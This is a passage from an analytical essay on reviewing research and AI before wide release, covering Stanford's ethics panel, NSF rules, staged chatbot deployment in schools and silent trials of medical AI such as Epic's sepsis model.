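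Nishi and colleagues investigated that question at ICLR, another large AI conference, which publishes its reviews even for rejected papers. They found 2,498 submissions that a reviewer had flagged for ethics review. Of these, 1,857 were rejected or withdrawn, and the team traced 446 that later appeared elsewhere in public. They then compared the two versions of each paper, looking for changes that addressed the reviewer's concern.

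| Change related to the ethics concern | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None visible | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly wording, such as a longer discussion of harms | 153 | 34% |
| Methods, procedures or both | 76 | 17% |

Among the 76 papers with substantive changes, some authors had added safety tests, obtained consent, removed identifying details or restricted access to data. Nishi and colleagues could not establish that the flags had caused these changes. They may also have missed some effects of the flags, because they could not see projects that authors had abandoned after being flagged and did not follow the papers that ICLR accepted. The 17% is not directly comparable with Stanford's 58%, because the 17% comes from reading two versions of each paper and the 58% from asking researchers what they thought.

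The team also read the full review histories of 25 papers. Authors often made concessions while the reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped those concessions after rejection, when the reviewers no longer had influence. Stanford's panel faces the same difficulty once HAI has paid, but its researchers make their commitments before doing most of the work, when keeping them is easier. Nishi and colleagues recommend an early ethics submission for conferences too, and want authors to disclose earlier flags in confidence when they resubmit a paper.

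### Objections from researchers

Bernstein had expected complaints about red tape and was surprised that every respondent would submit to the ESR again. No interviewee wanted a shorter statement, but nearly all said they would not have time for a more demanding process. One engineer called the final round of correspondence busy work because the questions were never going to change the research. Another researcher had a better experience when the panel asked how a team studying sea level would share its findings with nearby indigenous communities. The panel accepted the explanation that being closer to the ice did not expose a community to greater sea level rise. The survey reached only people whose projects HAI wanted to fund, so it would have missed anyone the extra work had discouraged from applying.

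The burden on panellists may be the harder problem. Magnus pointed out that reviewing 35 or 40 proposals is very different from reviewing 400 or 4,000. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that staff or junior researchers could screen proposals first, which they think would roughly halve the number professors need to read. But if the screeners missed a risk, the experts most likely to notice it would never see the proposal.

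Some researchers worried about academic freedom. Bernstein and colleagues reply that anyone who dislikes the process can seek money elsewhere. This is a reasonable answer for one programme at one university, but it would be weaker if the main public funders adopted the same condition, and Bernstein and colleagues accept that wider adoption would need further thought. One engineer argued that researchers should study technologies with worrying applications precisely because someone will develop them anyway. The ESR can partly accommodate this view, since it usually responds to a risk by asking for safeguards.

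Another engineer feared that funders would end up adding a score for social good to the score for scientific merit. Stanford's process gives some protection against this, because HAI judges merit before the panel sees a proposal. But in its 2024 letter, Stanford HAI advised NSF to put questions about societal harm into merit review itself, which is closer to what the engineer feared. One reason was that adding one or two reviewers would take less time than setting up a separate panel.

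Those involved also disagreed about how much power the reviewers should have. The organisers wanted them to act as coaches, but panellists tended to behave like journal reviewers, and at least one wanted to veto several projects. Of the 16 interviewees, 11 agreed to some extent that the ESR should be able to reject an especially problematic proposal, though five of those 11 wanted the panel to exhaust discussion first. A medical researcher doubted that a board should have this authority if it would suffer no consequences when a project it had approved went wrong. Bernstein and colleagues also recognise the opposite danger, that a panel which never presses anyone would only improve projects' reputations. The panel rejected no proposals in its first year, so its influence rested on delay, persuasion and the possibility of an unfavourable recommendation.

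### Other funders and the National Science Foundation

Stanford hoped that other institutions would copy the ESR. CASBS, the Stanford centre that helped to run it, announced support from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation for an expansion in *A Model for Reducing the Societal Harms of Research* (2022), but named no other university that had adopted it.

Several European funders already had ethics conditions. In Horizon 2020, the European Union's research programme from 2014 to 2020, every applicant filled in an ethics checklist. *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020* describes how two or more independent experts then screened proposals, usually after the scientific evaluation, as at Stanford. Serious or complex cases went on to a fuller assessment. Many Swedish funders ask applicants how they will deal with ethical issues and why the expected benefits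 justify the research, according to Stockholm University's *Ethics requirements from funding agencies*. These procedures cover research ethics in general, including the treatment of participants, so they may not examine effects on society as closely as the ESR does.

A funder can also keep some leverage after awarding a grant. According to its *Framework for research ethics*, the UK's Economic and Social Research Council (ESRC) considers suspending payments or ending a grant if an ethics committee requires changes so large that the project no longer qualifies for support.

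The largest opportunity to spread the idea in the United States was at NSF, a federal agency that funds research across the sciences. In the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, Congress told NSF to require applicants to address ethical and societal considerations where these applied. The text, reproduced in PolicyRisk's *§19052 Research ethics*, gave NSF 24 months from 9 August 2022 to revise its instructions. Applicants could state that they foresaw no risks. NSF's director had to evaluate their responses but could decide how much weight to give them in making awards. The Act also required NSF to encourage researchers to update their account of the risks in annual reports.

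NSF opened a public consultation on 27 August 2024, after the 24 months had run out. Its *Request for Information on the CHIPS and Science Act Section 10343* (2024) set a deadline of 15 November for comments. Stanford HAI replied that applicants already had to describe the possible benefits of their work under the Broader Impacts criterion, and that NSF could simply ask about possible harms as well. FASEB, a federation of biological and medical research societies, instead pointed to measures already in use at the National Institutes of Health (Seger, *FASEB Responds to RFI on Implementing CHIPS and Science Act*, 2024).

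NSF's policy-making body, the National Science Board (2025), has since reviewed how NSF judges proposals and recommended renaming Broader Impacts "Societal Benefits". The published summary of its recommendations does not mention reviewing societal harms. The board's staff survey also suggests that Stanford's proposal would have been difficult to carry out. While 96% of respondents thought it was clear how to assess intellectual merit, only 53% said the same of Broader Impacts, and 61% gave merit more weight.

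In June 2026 NSF published a draft replacement for its entire grant application guide. *NSF Proposes Sweeping Revision to PAPPG* (Cobb, 2026) covers the changes most relevant to biologists, including new rules on research security and dangerous experiments with pathogens. It does not mention a requirement to describe a project's risks to society, but it covers only some of the changes. Public comments closed on 24 August 2026, two years after the deadline Congress had set.

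## Proposals to release chatbots to selected sectors first

Conditions on research grants do not apply to a company that pays for its own research. OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot based on its GPT-3.5 language model, to the general public in November 2022, and by January 2023 it had 100 million monthly users. The Los Angeles school district banned it in December 2022, and New York City blocked it on school devices the next month. By August 2023 both were moving towards allowing it, as Mills Rodrigo recounts in *America’s Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums* (2026).

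According to Wang, Cooper and Eby (2024), in *From human-centered to social-centered artificial intelligence*, OpenAI tested before release whether the model followed instructions and whether its answers were truthful, toxic or biased. Staff and outside collaborators also tried to provoke bad outputs. Wang and colleagues object that OpenAI considered individual users in these tests but not institutions such as schools and courts. For example, OpenAI offered teachers no way to recognise ChatGPT's writing until two months after the launch. The detector it then released identified only 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing. If ChatGPT had written one essay in five, more than half of the flagged essays would have been students' own work.

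### Phased evaluation modelled on drug trials

Wang and colleagues first circulated their alternative in 2023. They draw on medicine, where researchers try a new drug on small groups and make any necessary changes before the public can have it. They want large AI laboratories to adopt a version of this process in three phases.

1. During design and development, social scientists and people from the affected communities help decide what problem the system should solve. They might conclude that a narrower tool would do the job with less disruption. Focus groups with teachers could have told OpenAI before the launch that schools would need a way to detect AI-written work. An early paid version that kept no user data might have helped companies such as Samsung, whose engineers pasted confidential source code into ChatGPT.
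2. The laboratory then gives the system to specific groups that it is likely to affect heavily, instead of opening it to everyone. Researchers study how these people use it in their actual surroundings and report back to the developers. After the wide release, the same groups remain in contact with the laboratory, which uses their reports to decide which problems to fix first.
3. Over the following years, researchers compare what they predicted with what happened, using fieldwork and large-scale statistics.

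A drug trial usually has a comparison group, and its researchers state in advance what result would count as success. Wang and colleagues ask mainly for descriptions of use, and they set no threshold for stopping or widening a release. Their method is therefore better at finding harms nobody had thought of than at deciding whether a known harm is serious enough to delay a release.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge several other weaknesses. The researchers would still choose which communities to include and on what terms. Some marginalised communities are unusually optimistic about technology and might underrate its risks. Findings from one place may not apply to a system used worldwide. The process would also slow down AI development, a delay they consider necessary. A laboratory racing its competitors may disagree, so they also call for regulation, and for laboratories to give social scientists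 real power over decisions.

### Expert previews, science first and the textbook comparison

On 31 May 2023 the OECD, an intergovernmental group of mostly wealthy countries, brought together three co-chairs and 14 experts to discuss how governments might control the release of powerful models. The OECD's *Expert Roundtable on Generative AI* records several ideas without naming who proposed them. One was that regulators, researchers, advocacy groups and auditors could try a model before its release. Another was that governments could borrow the evidence standards used for digital health products, which would put the burden of proof on the developer. A third was to run randomised trials of AI applications in large companies, and one written contribution suggested longer testing for riskier uses.

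The participants named weak enforcement as the main difficulty, and noted that powerful models were already circulating through open releases and leaks. Some contributors warned in writing that broad laws and lengthy certification could stifle innovation. Several participants preferred to regulate particular uses. This favours sector-level controls, because an education ministry can decide which products its schools buy even though it cannot recall a leaked model.

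United Nations University's *The Great AI Release* argues that scientists should have received chatbots first. Its main example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures. Scientists check their results through experiments, replication and peer review, so they are more likely than the public to catch a system's mistakes. The public could then have received lower-risk applications in stages, while schools taught people how to use them and governments prepared help for displaced workers.

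AlphaFold is weak support for this plan because it was designed for one scientific task and has little in common with a chatbot that anyone can use to write essays. Peer review also does not stop scientists from misusing a model. United Nations University concedes that restricting AI to institutions was impractical. Open models would have reached the public anyway, a cautious company would have lost customers to its rivals, and disabled people and small businesses would have gone without useful tools.

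In *Is it fair that a new textbook requires far more approval* (Giannini), Stefania Giannini, UNESCO's head of education, pointed out that most countries check new textbooks for accuracy, age suitability and bias, while AI tools often enter classrooms without any review. Fewer than 10% of the roughly 450 schools and universities in a UNESCO survey had policies or formal guidance on generative AI. Unlike a textbook, which is the same for every pupil and doesn't change until the next edition, a chatbot gives varying answers, and its developer can replace the underlying model overnight. A ministry would therefore need to approve a particular version and check it again after each major change.

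### What a sector-first release must specify

None of these proposals is detailed enough to carry out. A workable plan would have to settle the following matters before anyone gets access.

The planners need to rank sectors and uses by risk. They could consider how bad a mistake would be, whether a professional would notice it in time, and whether the harm could be undone. In education, practice questions in a supervised lesson would be much less risky than marking exams, and counselling a pupil in crisis would be among the riskiest uses. Age could be another criterion. The OECD has since recommended that schools introduce AI gradually, just as they give young children blunt scissors and keep chemistry labs locked until pupils have had training. New York City's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, made a similar comparison with kitchen stoves at a press conference (NYC Mayor's Office, 2026).

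Releasing a system to the lowest-risk users first conflicts with Wang and colleagues' plan to have the most heavily affected people test it early. Starting with low-risk users protects vulnerable people at first but reveals little about what will happen when they get access. One way to reconcile the two approaches is to include vulnerable users from the beginning under much closer supervision.

The plan must also specify who qualifies for access and who chooses among them. If only enthusiastic schools take part, the results may be better than an ordinary school would achieve. Stakeholders in the sector should help select the measures, because a developer may choose whatever its product already does well. For each measure, the planners need to choose a comparison group and justify the choice, because a tutoring chatbot may produce better results than a worksheet but worse results than an extra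 hour with a teacher.

Finally, the release must have written rules for stopping or widening it, and a named body with the power to enforce them. The rules need thresholds, which OpenAI did not set for GPT-2.

### An illustration: a tutor for secondary schools

This example and its numbers are invented. A company has built a chatbot that helps pupils aged 14 to 16 with maths and science. The education ministry appoints a panel of teachers, parents, pupils, statisticians and disability specialists. The company can withdraw the chatbot at any time, but only the panel can widen access to it.

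The teachers insist, with good reason, on measuring what pupils can do without the tutor. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) found that undergraduates who had a chatbot write for them submitted better essays, but the advantage had disappeared when they wrote unaided a week later. The parents add referrals for mental health crises to the measures, and the disability specialists ask for separate results for their pupils.

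| Stage | Who gets the tutor | Comparison | Widen if | Stop if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised sessions, 8 weeks | 200 pupils in 5 schools; a human approves every message | 200 pupils with human tutors only | Fewer than 1 draft in 200 has a factual error | Any draft encourages self-harm |
| Randomised trial, 1 year | 10,000 pupils in 100 schools, chosen by lot | 10,000 pupils in 100 other schools | Unaided scores rise, and poorer pupils do not fall behind | Mid-year tests show a clear loss |
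| District release, 1 year | 100,000 pupils in 50 districts, chosen by lot | 100,000 pupils in 50 districts that wait a year | The gain in scores persists | Crisis referrals exceed the comparison group's by more than 62 |
| General availability to schools | Any secondary school | Yearly unaided tests in a sample of schools | No further step | A new version fails the tests from the supervised stage |

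If the first stage produces 10,000 drafts and none is dangerous, the rate of dangerous drafts could still be as high as 3 in 10,000 by the rule of three. That result would justify a larger trial but not a general release.

In the second stage, the panel draws whole schools by lot, because pupils share teachers and talk to one another. This makes the result less precise than 20,000 independent pupils would. With equal groups, the standard error of the difference in scores, measured in standard deviations (SD), is roughly:

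SE = √[(4/*J*) × (*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*m*)]

Here *J* is the number of schools, *m* is the number of pupils tested in each, and *ρ* is the share of the variation in scores that lies between schools. For 200 schools, 100 pupils in each and a *ρ* of 0.05, the standard error is 0.034 SD, and the 95% confidence interval extends about 0.07 SD either side of the estimate. Ignoring the grouping of pupils by school would give a misleadingly narrow margin of 0.03 SD. For the 25 poorest pupils in each school, the margin is about 0.08 SD.

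The panel will widen access only if the interval for all pupils lies above zero and the interval for poorer pupils lies above −0.10 SD. Suppose the tutor raises scores by 0.10 SD overall (interval 0.03 to 0.17), enough to move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. The estimate for poorer pupils is −0.04 (interval −0.12 to 0.04), so the tutor fails the second condition because the interval extends below −0.10. The panel keeps the tutor in the 100 schools and asks the company to find out why poorer pupils benefit less. The company must also repeat the trial before expanding access.

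The third stage is large enough to look for some rarer harms. If 5 pupils in 1,000 normally have a crisis referral each year, each group of 100,000 should have about 500. The tutor group would have over 62 more referrals than the other group by chance alone in only about 1 in 40 trials, which is the reason for the limit in the table. But if the tutor caused 50 extra referrals, a rise of 10%, the difference would probably stay under the limit and the release would continue. Differences between districts would make the comparison even less precise.

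### Limits of a sector trial

Something like the supervised stage has been tried in schools. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) describes a trial in which Google's LearnLM team and Eedi, a maths education platform, tested an AI tutor on 165 pupils in five UK secondary schools. Seventeen human tutors checked every message before a pupil saw it. They approved 76.4% of the 3,617 drafts with no change or a tiny one, such as deleting an emoji. A later review of the messages they had edited or rewritten found five factual errors and nothing harmful.

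Pupils with the supervised AI solved the first problem on the next topic 66.2% of the time, compared with 60.7% for pupils with a human tutor alone. The 95% interval for the difference ran from −1.4 to +12.4 percentage points, so the AI may have made no difference. Tutors most often edited the AI's drafts because of their pace, as the AI kept asking questions after pupils had lost patience. The trial did not test the AI without human tutors, so it is hard to say how it would perform if a school removed them to save money.

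Time creates a similar problem, because a model can become outdated before its trial results are published. The trial ran in May and June 2025, and by the time the results came out Google was recommending Gemini 2.5 Pro for repeating it. The invented tutor would need more than two years to reach general availability, so its underlying model would be badly out of date by then. Shorter trials could help. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) describes practitioner-led randomised trials of an AI tutor called Medly in biology, chemistry and physics. Pupils preparing for GCSEs, the exams that English pupils usually take at 16, used either Medly or their ordinary revision methods. Repeating such trials for each new version would keep the evidence current, but a few weeks of revision cannot show how years of relying on a tutor affect pupils.

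General-purpose chatbots are also difficult to confine to one sector. *What Do the NYC and LAUSD AI Moratoriums Mean* (Ross, 2026) points out that pupils who cannot use AI on a school device can still use it on their own. *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (Klein, 2026) reports that AI is also very difficult to keep out of school software, because suppliers keep adding it to products that districts already use. These gaps weaken both the restriction and the trial. If half the comparison pupils use ChatGPT at home, the trial compares the tutor with the current mixture of homework and chatbots. That may be what a school needs to choose a product, but it does not show how pupils would do without AI.

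If the tutor works, delaying its release deprives pupils of useful help. Suppose a million pupils would use it immediately, but larger trials limit it to 10,000 in the first year and 100,000 in the second. Pupils would then miss 1.89 million pupil-years of tutoring. Whether they would be worse off depends on the tutor. Contractor and Reyes summarise a trial in Turkish high schools, where access to a plain chatbot lowered maths scores by 0.19 SD. A version that gave hints designed by teachers changed them by only −0.01 SD.

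If the new tutor might either raise scores by 0.10 SD or lower them by 0.19 SD, the expected gain and loss are equal when the probability of harm, *p*, satisfies 0.19*p* = 0.10(1 − *p*). On test scores alone, immediate release would therefore be better than waiting only if *p* is below about 34%. The calculation leaves out what the trials teach everyone about the next tutor. It also assumes that schools would discover a harmful tutor and drop it after two years, which they might not do without a comparison group.

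Some effects appear only when almost everyone has the technology. A district trial could show whether schools hire fewer teachers, but not whether universities stop trusting application essays or whether fewer people train to teach. The third phase of Wang and colleagues' plan, years of study after release, may be the only way to study those wider effects.

### The argument for gradual public deployment

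Wang and colleagues quote OpenAI, which presented ChatGPT's release as part of a process in which it would "deploy, get feedback, and refine". The company releases each model to the public when it is ready and uses what it learns to improve the next. The strength of this approach is that millions of people will try things no panel would think of. A developer that waits for a complete list of risks could wait forever. A series of modest improvements also gives society more time to adapt than if a very capable system arrived suddenly.

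Some evidence suggests that releasing a chatbot to the general public helps its developer reduce errors. ChatGPT users could rate answers thumbs up or down and add comments. OpenAI used their reports of false answers, along with other data, to train GPT-4 to make fewer factual errors than GPT-3.5. A trial in a few hundred schools would have produced far fewer reports, and none from lawyers or programmers.

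Wang and colleagues reply that a feedback button in the chat window collects only users' opinions, and many of the people affected are not users. A student who gets a finished essay in ten seconds may well give it a thumbs up, but the teacher who has to mark it can't use the button to object. Schools and employers also had to adjust by rewriting their rules, redesigning assignments and handling false accusations of cheating, and those with less money and expertise were least able to do so.

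Another difficulty with public deployment is that some harms take years to appear. *The world needs a 'premortem' on generative AI* (2024), from the US research institute Brookings, notes that some teachers and parents worried about distraction when smartphones arrived, but enthusiasm for the devices drowned out most of that concern. The enthusiasm faded only as problems with pupils' attention and well-being emerged. Brookings therefore set up a task force to look for the harms of AI in education now, rather than wait five or ten years for them to appear. Leonie Haimson, who co-chairs a parents' group on student privacy, told Fortune (2026) that schools took over ten years to ban phones.

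It is less clear whether users can judge the effect on their own learning. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, students who had used AI predicted its effect on their test scores fairly accurately, while those who had not used it overestimated the effect. But the students had just taken a test on the material, a check that most people who use a chatbot for homework don't get. Feedback from public use is likely to be most valuable for visible faults, such as an invented fact, and least valuable for effects that can only be seen by comparing users with similar people who did not use a chatbot.

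### The debate over schools in 2025 and 2026

Experiments have produced better evidence about learning, but the results vary with the tool's design and how students use it. Contractor and Reyes gave some of their 211 undergraduates access to ordinary AI tools for up to 35 minutes while they studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay. Those with access scored 0.28 SD higher on a test immediately afterwards and 0.21 SD higher a week later. The gains lasted for students who used AI for explanations. In Nigeria, teacher-guided after-school English sessions with Microsoft's Copilot chatbot raised scores by 0.24 SD. These results are weak evidence about eight-year-olds, or about teenagers who have used AI for five years.

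In April 2026, Fairplay, a US child advocacy group, led a call for a five-year pause on generative AI products for pupils in US and Canadian schools, from preschool to the end of high school. Fairplay's *Coalition of Organizations and Experts Calls for Pause on Generative AI* (2026) sets five conditions for using a product after that:

- It improves learning without doing pupils' thinking for them or getting in the way of human relationships.
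- It is absolutely safe, including for mental health and privacy.
- Pupils do not use it to cheat.
- It gives enough weight to civil rights, ethics and the climate.
- It never replaces teachers.

During the pause, governments would commission independent audits of existing products, compile a register of those in use and design a process for vetting new ones. Fortune reports that the coalition wants a permanent ban on any product that fails its safety tests.

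Some of these conditions would be impossible to meet, because no trial can rule out every small risk and no company can guarantee that pupils will never cheat. Fairplay states that pupils with AI tutors do worse on tests even when the tutor withholds answers, which does not fit the Turkish result of −0.01 SD. The group also quotes a stronger argument from one of its supporters, Emily Cherkin, that no children's hospital would prescribe an untested drug. But researchers test drugs on children in small, closely watched trials before doctors can prescribe them widely. The comparison therefore supports a staged release at least as well as a complete pause, which would leave schools in 2031 with product audits but few classroom results.

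Teachers' organisations have also asked for pauses. The Massachusetts Teachers Association's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and EdTech Campaign Toolkit* (2026) calls for keeping AI out of public education until people fully understand its dangers. *Why California teachers want a statewide pause on AI in classrooms*, an opinion article in CalMatters (2 December 2026), names more achievable conditions, teacher training and stronger privacy protection.

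New York City has come closest to a staged release. In March 2026 its school system proposed guidelines that left most decisions about pupils' use of AI to individual teachers. After parents protested, Chancellor Kamar Samuels admitted the draft had "missed the mark". The city responded on 2 September by announcing a one-year moratorium on generative AI for pupils up to eighth grade, when most are 13 or 14. The moratorium covers nearly 600,000 children, according to *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (NYC Mayor's Office, 2026). Up to 50,000 high school students may take part in pilots of five tools, with at most five classes per school and a trained teacher present. According to *NYC's DOE AI Ban?* (Hidalgo, 2026), the city also blocked ChatGPT and similar chatbots in every grade, and more than 38 classroom programs were dropped or had their AI features switched off.

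The pilots are less convincing as an experiment. *A Note from Chancellor Samuels* says that any high school can apply and that officials decide case by case. The city was still developing a "limited evaluation plan" when it announced the tools. Its existing software review covers privacy and security, but not bias or whether a tool helps students learn. A coalition that includes students, teachers, parents and outside experts will publish recommendations in April 2027, before the end-of-year exams. If more schools apply than the city can admit, it could choose among them at random and use the rest as a comparison group at little extra cost.

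Mills Rodrigo reports that a coalition of teachers, students and parents objected to the pilots and to the lack of measures for judging the tools. Martina Meijer, a fourth-grade teacher, thought the city was wrong to exempt high school students, because teenagers may turn to chatbots for emotional support. If she is right, ranking pupils by age alone gives some of the most vulnerable access first. The city bans companion chatbots in all grades, but a student may still confide in an ordinary chatbot at home.

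On the same day, Los Angeles announced a stricter policy, a one-year moratorium on generative AI on school devices for all of its roughly 378,000 pupils. The district avoids choosing who gets access first, but it will have no pilots to learn from when it writes its longer-term policy.

Some companies have responded with promises to protect pupils. The American Federation of Teachers, a large union, drew up ten standards that a district can add to its contract with a supplier. They forbid training AI on pupils' data and require the supplier to report a data breach within 72 hours. Keierleber reports in *Microsoft Pledges to Bake Safety Into AI for Schools* that Microsoft accepted the standards in September 2026 and Anthropic followed. If a company breaks the terms, a district can end the contract and seek damages. Kelly Clancy, a New York parent who campaigned for the moratorium, called the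 standards "a giant nothingburger" because they did not deal properly with AI's effects on learning and well-being.

Google, the largest supplier of education technology to US schools, has been in a dispute with several districts over AI in its software. It told districts opting out of its AI features that they would lose access to its search engine, and in early December 39 Democrats in Washington asked federal regulators to investigate. A district can insist on a trial before it buys a separate AI tutor, but it has much less bargaining power when a supplier adds AI to software its schools already use every day.

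## Medical AI: silent tests, pilots and trials before wide use

Hospitals, like schools, often receive AI inside software they already use. In 2018, Epic Systems, an American company that makes patient-record software, released a model for predicting sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals were using it by 2021, when University of Michigan researchers reported that it missed most cases. Medicine also has a more cautious process, on which Wang and colleagues based their plan for chatbots. Developers test a system on old data, then on new patients without affecting their care, before letting clinicians act on its output.

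### From past records to routine use

| Step | What happens | What it can newly reveal | Clinicians and patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past records | Developers compare predictions with known outcomes | Whether the model can recognise the condition at all | Clinicians help define the condition; patients contribute only data |
| Silent trial | The model runs on new patients, but staff cannot see its output | Broken data connections; changes in patients or equipment | Clinicians work as usual and help to explain errors; families can raise concerns |
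| Supervised pilot | A few clinicians see the output and make every decision | Late, confusing or ignored advice | Clinicians help redesign the tool, which now affects patients' care |
| Comparative trial | Some clinicians or patients get the tool and others do not, preferably by lot | Whether the tool improves care or health | Patients consent and report how they feel |
| Monitoring | The hospital tracks routine use | Rare harms, falling accuracy, careless checking | Staff and patients report problems |

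A test on past records can mislead because researchers know how each case ended. They might leave out patients who turned out to have a different illness, but a hospital cannot know who those patients are when they first arrive. *DEPLOYR*, a paper on installing models in hospital record systems, notes that silent trials can expose this kind of mistake.

In *The silent trial*, Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) describe a more mundane fault. Their team at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children had trained a model to predict from ultrasound scans which infants with swollen kidneys would need surgery. They measured its accuracy by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a model scores a random patient with the condition higher than a random patient without it. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUROC of 1.

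The model scored 0.90 on old scans it had not seen in training. In a silent trial from August to December 2020, it scored 0.50 and marked every kidney as needing surgery. The new patients were younger, and more of the obstructed kidneys were on the right side, but adjusting for age and side barely helped. The main cause was that the old scans were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. Converting them raised the score to 0.85.

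Because the team had used these patients to find the fault, it tested the retrained model on different patients in a second silent trial, where the model scored 0.91. It flagged 97% of the kidneys that needed surgery but also 46% of those that did not, so only about a fifth of the flagged kidneys needed surgery. The model is therefore better suited to identifying infants who can skip further tests than to choosing which infants should have surgery.

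The silent trial may have prevented little harm in this case, because clinicians would soon have noticed a model that recommended surgery for everyone. The trial would have mattered more if the file format had lowered the score to, say, 0.75, because nobody could have noticed that drop from a few patients.

Families answered a questionnaire, which showed that they did not know how the model would be used in their care. The team considered their concerns when designing the clinicians' screen, and patient representatives helped judge whether the tool was practical.

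*Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a silent trial at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London, where a model predicted the length of 1,052 stays over six months in 2024. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, found that silent trials were still not standardised across hospitals. It also found little direct evidence on how hospitals monitor models in routine use or decide when to retire them.

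A silent trial cannot show what clinicians will do with the output, and even a comparative trial may not measure patients' health. *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice* (Han, Acosta and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 86 trials. 81% of them reported a positive main result, but most of the results concerned how well clinicians or systems detected disease. Finding more polyps, for example, does not establish that patients live longer.

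### The Epic sepsis model: wide use first

Sepsis is an extreme response to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic's model updated each patient's risk score every 15 minutes, and hospitals could set it to alert staff when the score passed a threshold. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 from tests at three sites.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) examined 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients. The stays took place between December 2018 and October 2019, according to HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021). Patients developed sepsis in 7% of the stays. The Epic sepsis model had an AUROC of only 0.63. It failed to identify two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and raised frequent false alarms.

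Epic disputed the findings, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Epic and the researchers disagreed partly over what counted as sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a member of the team said Epic's analysis was not wrong but relied on billing codes, which were too imprecise to be clinically meaningful. The model also used antibiotic orders as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so an alert based on that order may come too late to help.

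Results elsewhere varied widely. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside tests with scores from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies and found an average score of 0.65. With this much variation, a good result at one hospital is weak evidence of how the model will perform at the next, so each hospital would have needed its own silent trial.

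Epic released a second version in 2022. It used a different statistical method, dealt with earlier criticisms, and let hospitals adjust the model using data from their own past patients. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that outside criticism influenced the redesign.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the new version of a sepsis prediction model on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. The new version triggered the alerts while the old one ran silently. The new version had a higher AUROC at every site, ranging from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one.

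False alarms remained common. When the researchers set the new model to catch 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. To find one patient who would develop it within 12 hours, staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts. The score needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. Michigan would have missed more patients if it had used Emory's threshold, and Emory would have had more false alarms if it had used Michigan's.

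Wong and colleagues would ideally have tested both versions silently at the same time, but the hospitals already depended on sepsis alerts and could not switch them off. Wide use had made the product harder to test and the corrected version slow to spread. In August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version, while more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

These findings do not show how many patients the first version harmed. Doctors may have recognised many of the cases it missed, and neither study measured whether the alerts changed the number of deaths.

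### AI Consult: clinicians reshape a tool

Penda Health, a social enterprise, runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a year's internship, see most of the patients. Penda's AI Consult sends the clinicians' notes, without the patient's identity, to a language model that looks for mistakes. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda developed it.

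In the first version, released in February 2024, clinicians pressed a button to ask for advice. Penda's quality team audited 100 random cases and found no unsafe advice. But *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) later reported that physicians who reviewed 1,469 records from July to September 2024 found actively harmful recommendations in 115 of them (7.8%). Of these, 67 appeared in the final notes. In 118 cases, however, the clinician's first notes contained a risk that was fully resolved after the tool's advice.

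If 7.8% of cases contained harmful advice, the chance of finding none in a random 100 would be 0.922^100, or about 0.03%, so chance is unlikely to explain the clean audit. The two sets of reviewers probably judged harm differently, or the advice had become worse since the audit. The discrepancy matters because the audit helped persuade Penda's leaders to try the tool more widely.

Penda rebuilt the tool for January 2025 and kept changing it during a month of live use. Its staff tested early versions, followed clinicians at work, and collected their comments through surveys and online meetings.

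| Problem | Change |
|---|---|
| Clinicians used the tool in only about 60% of visits | It checks every visit automatically |
| Advice came after the clinician had explained the plan to the patient | It checks each part of the notes as soon as the clinician moves on |
| Too many urgent alerts about gaps in the patient's history | A more lenient threshold |
| Clinicians waited in case a warning was on its way | A green tick when the tool finds no problem |
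| Answers slowed down when many clinicians used the tool at once | New code, with answers in under three seconds on average |

The slow answers had not appeared in testing before the launch, and Penda found them only by watching clinicians in real clinics. In the finished version, a yellow bell marks a moderate concern, which the clinician can ignore. A serious concern triggers a red pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge, though they can still reject the advice.

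### The 2025 comparison

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. The tool ran silently for the other half, so Penda could see which alerts they would have received. Korom and colleagues compared nearly 40,000 visits between the two groups.

In the first month, clinicians who saw the red alerts left almost as many of the problems unresolved as clinicians who did not see them. Penda then began coaching them and telling each one how they compared with colleagues. The study therefore tested the software combined with coaching and feedback, and a clinic that installed only the software might benefit less.

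A panel of 108 physicians rated the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used the tool. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. It prevented one diagnostic error in about every 18 visits and one treatment error in about every 14.

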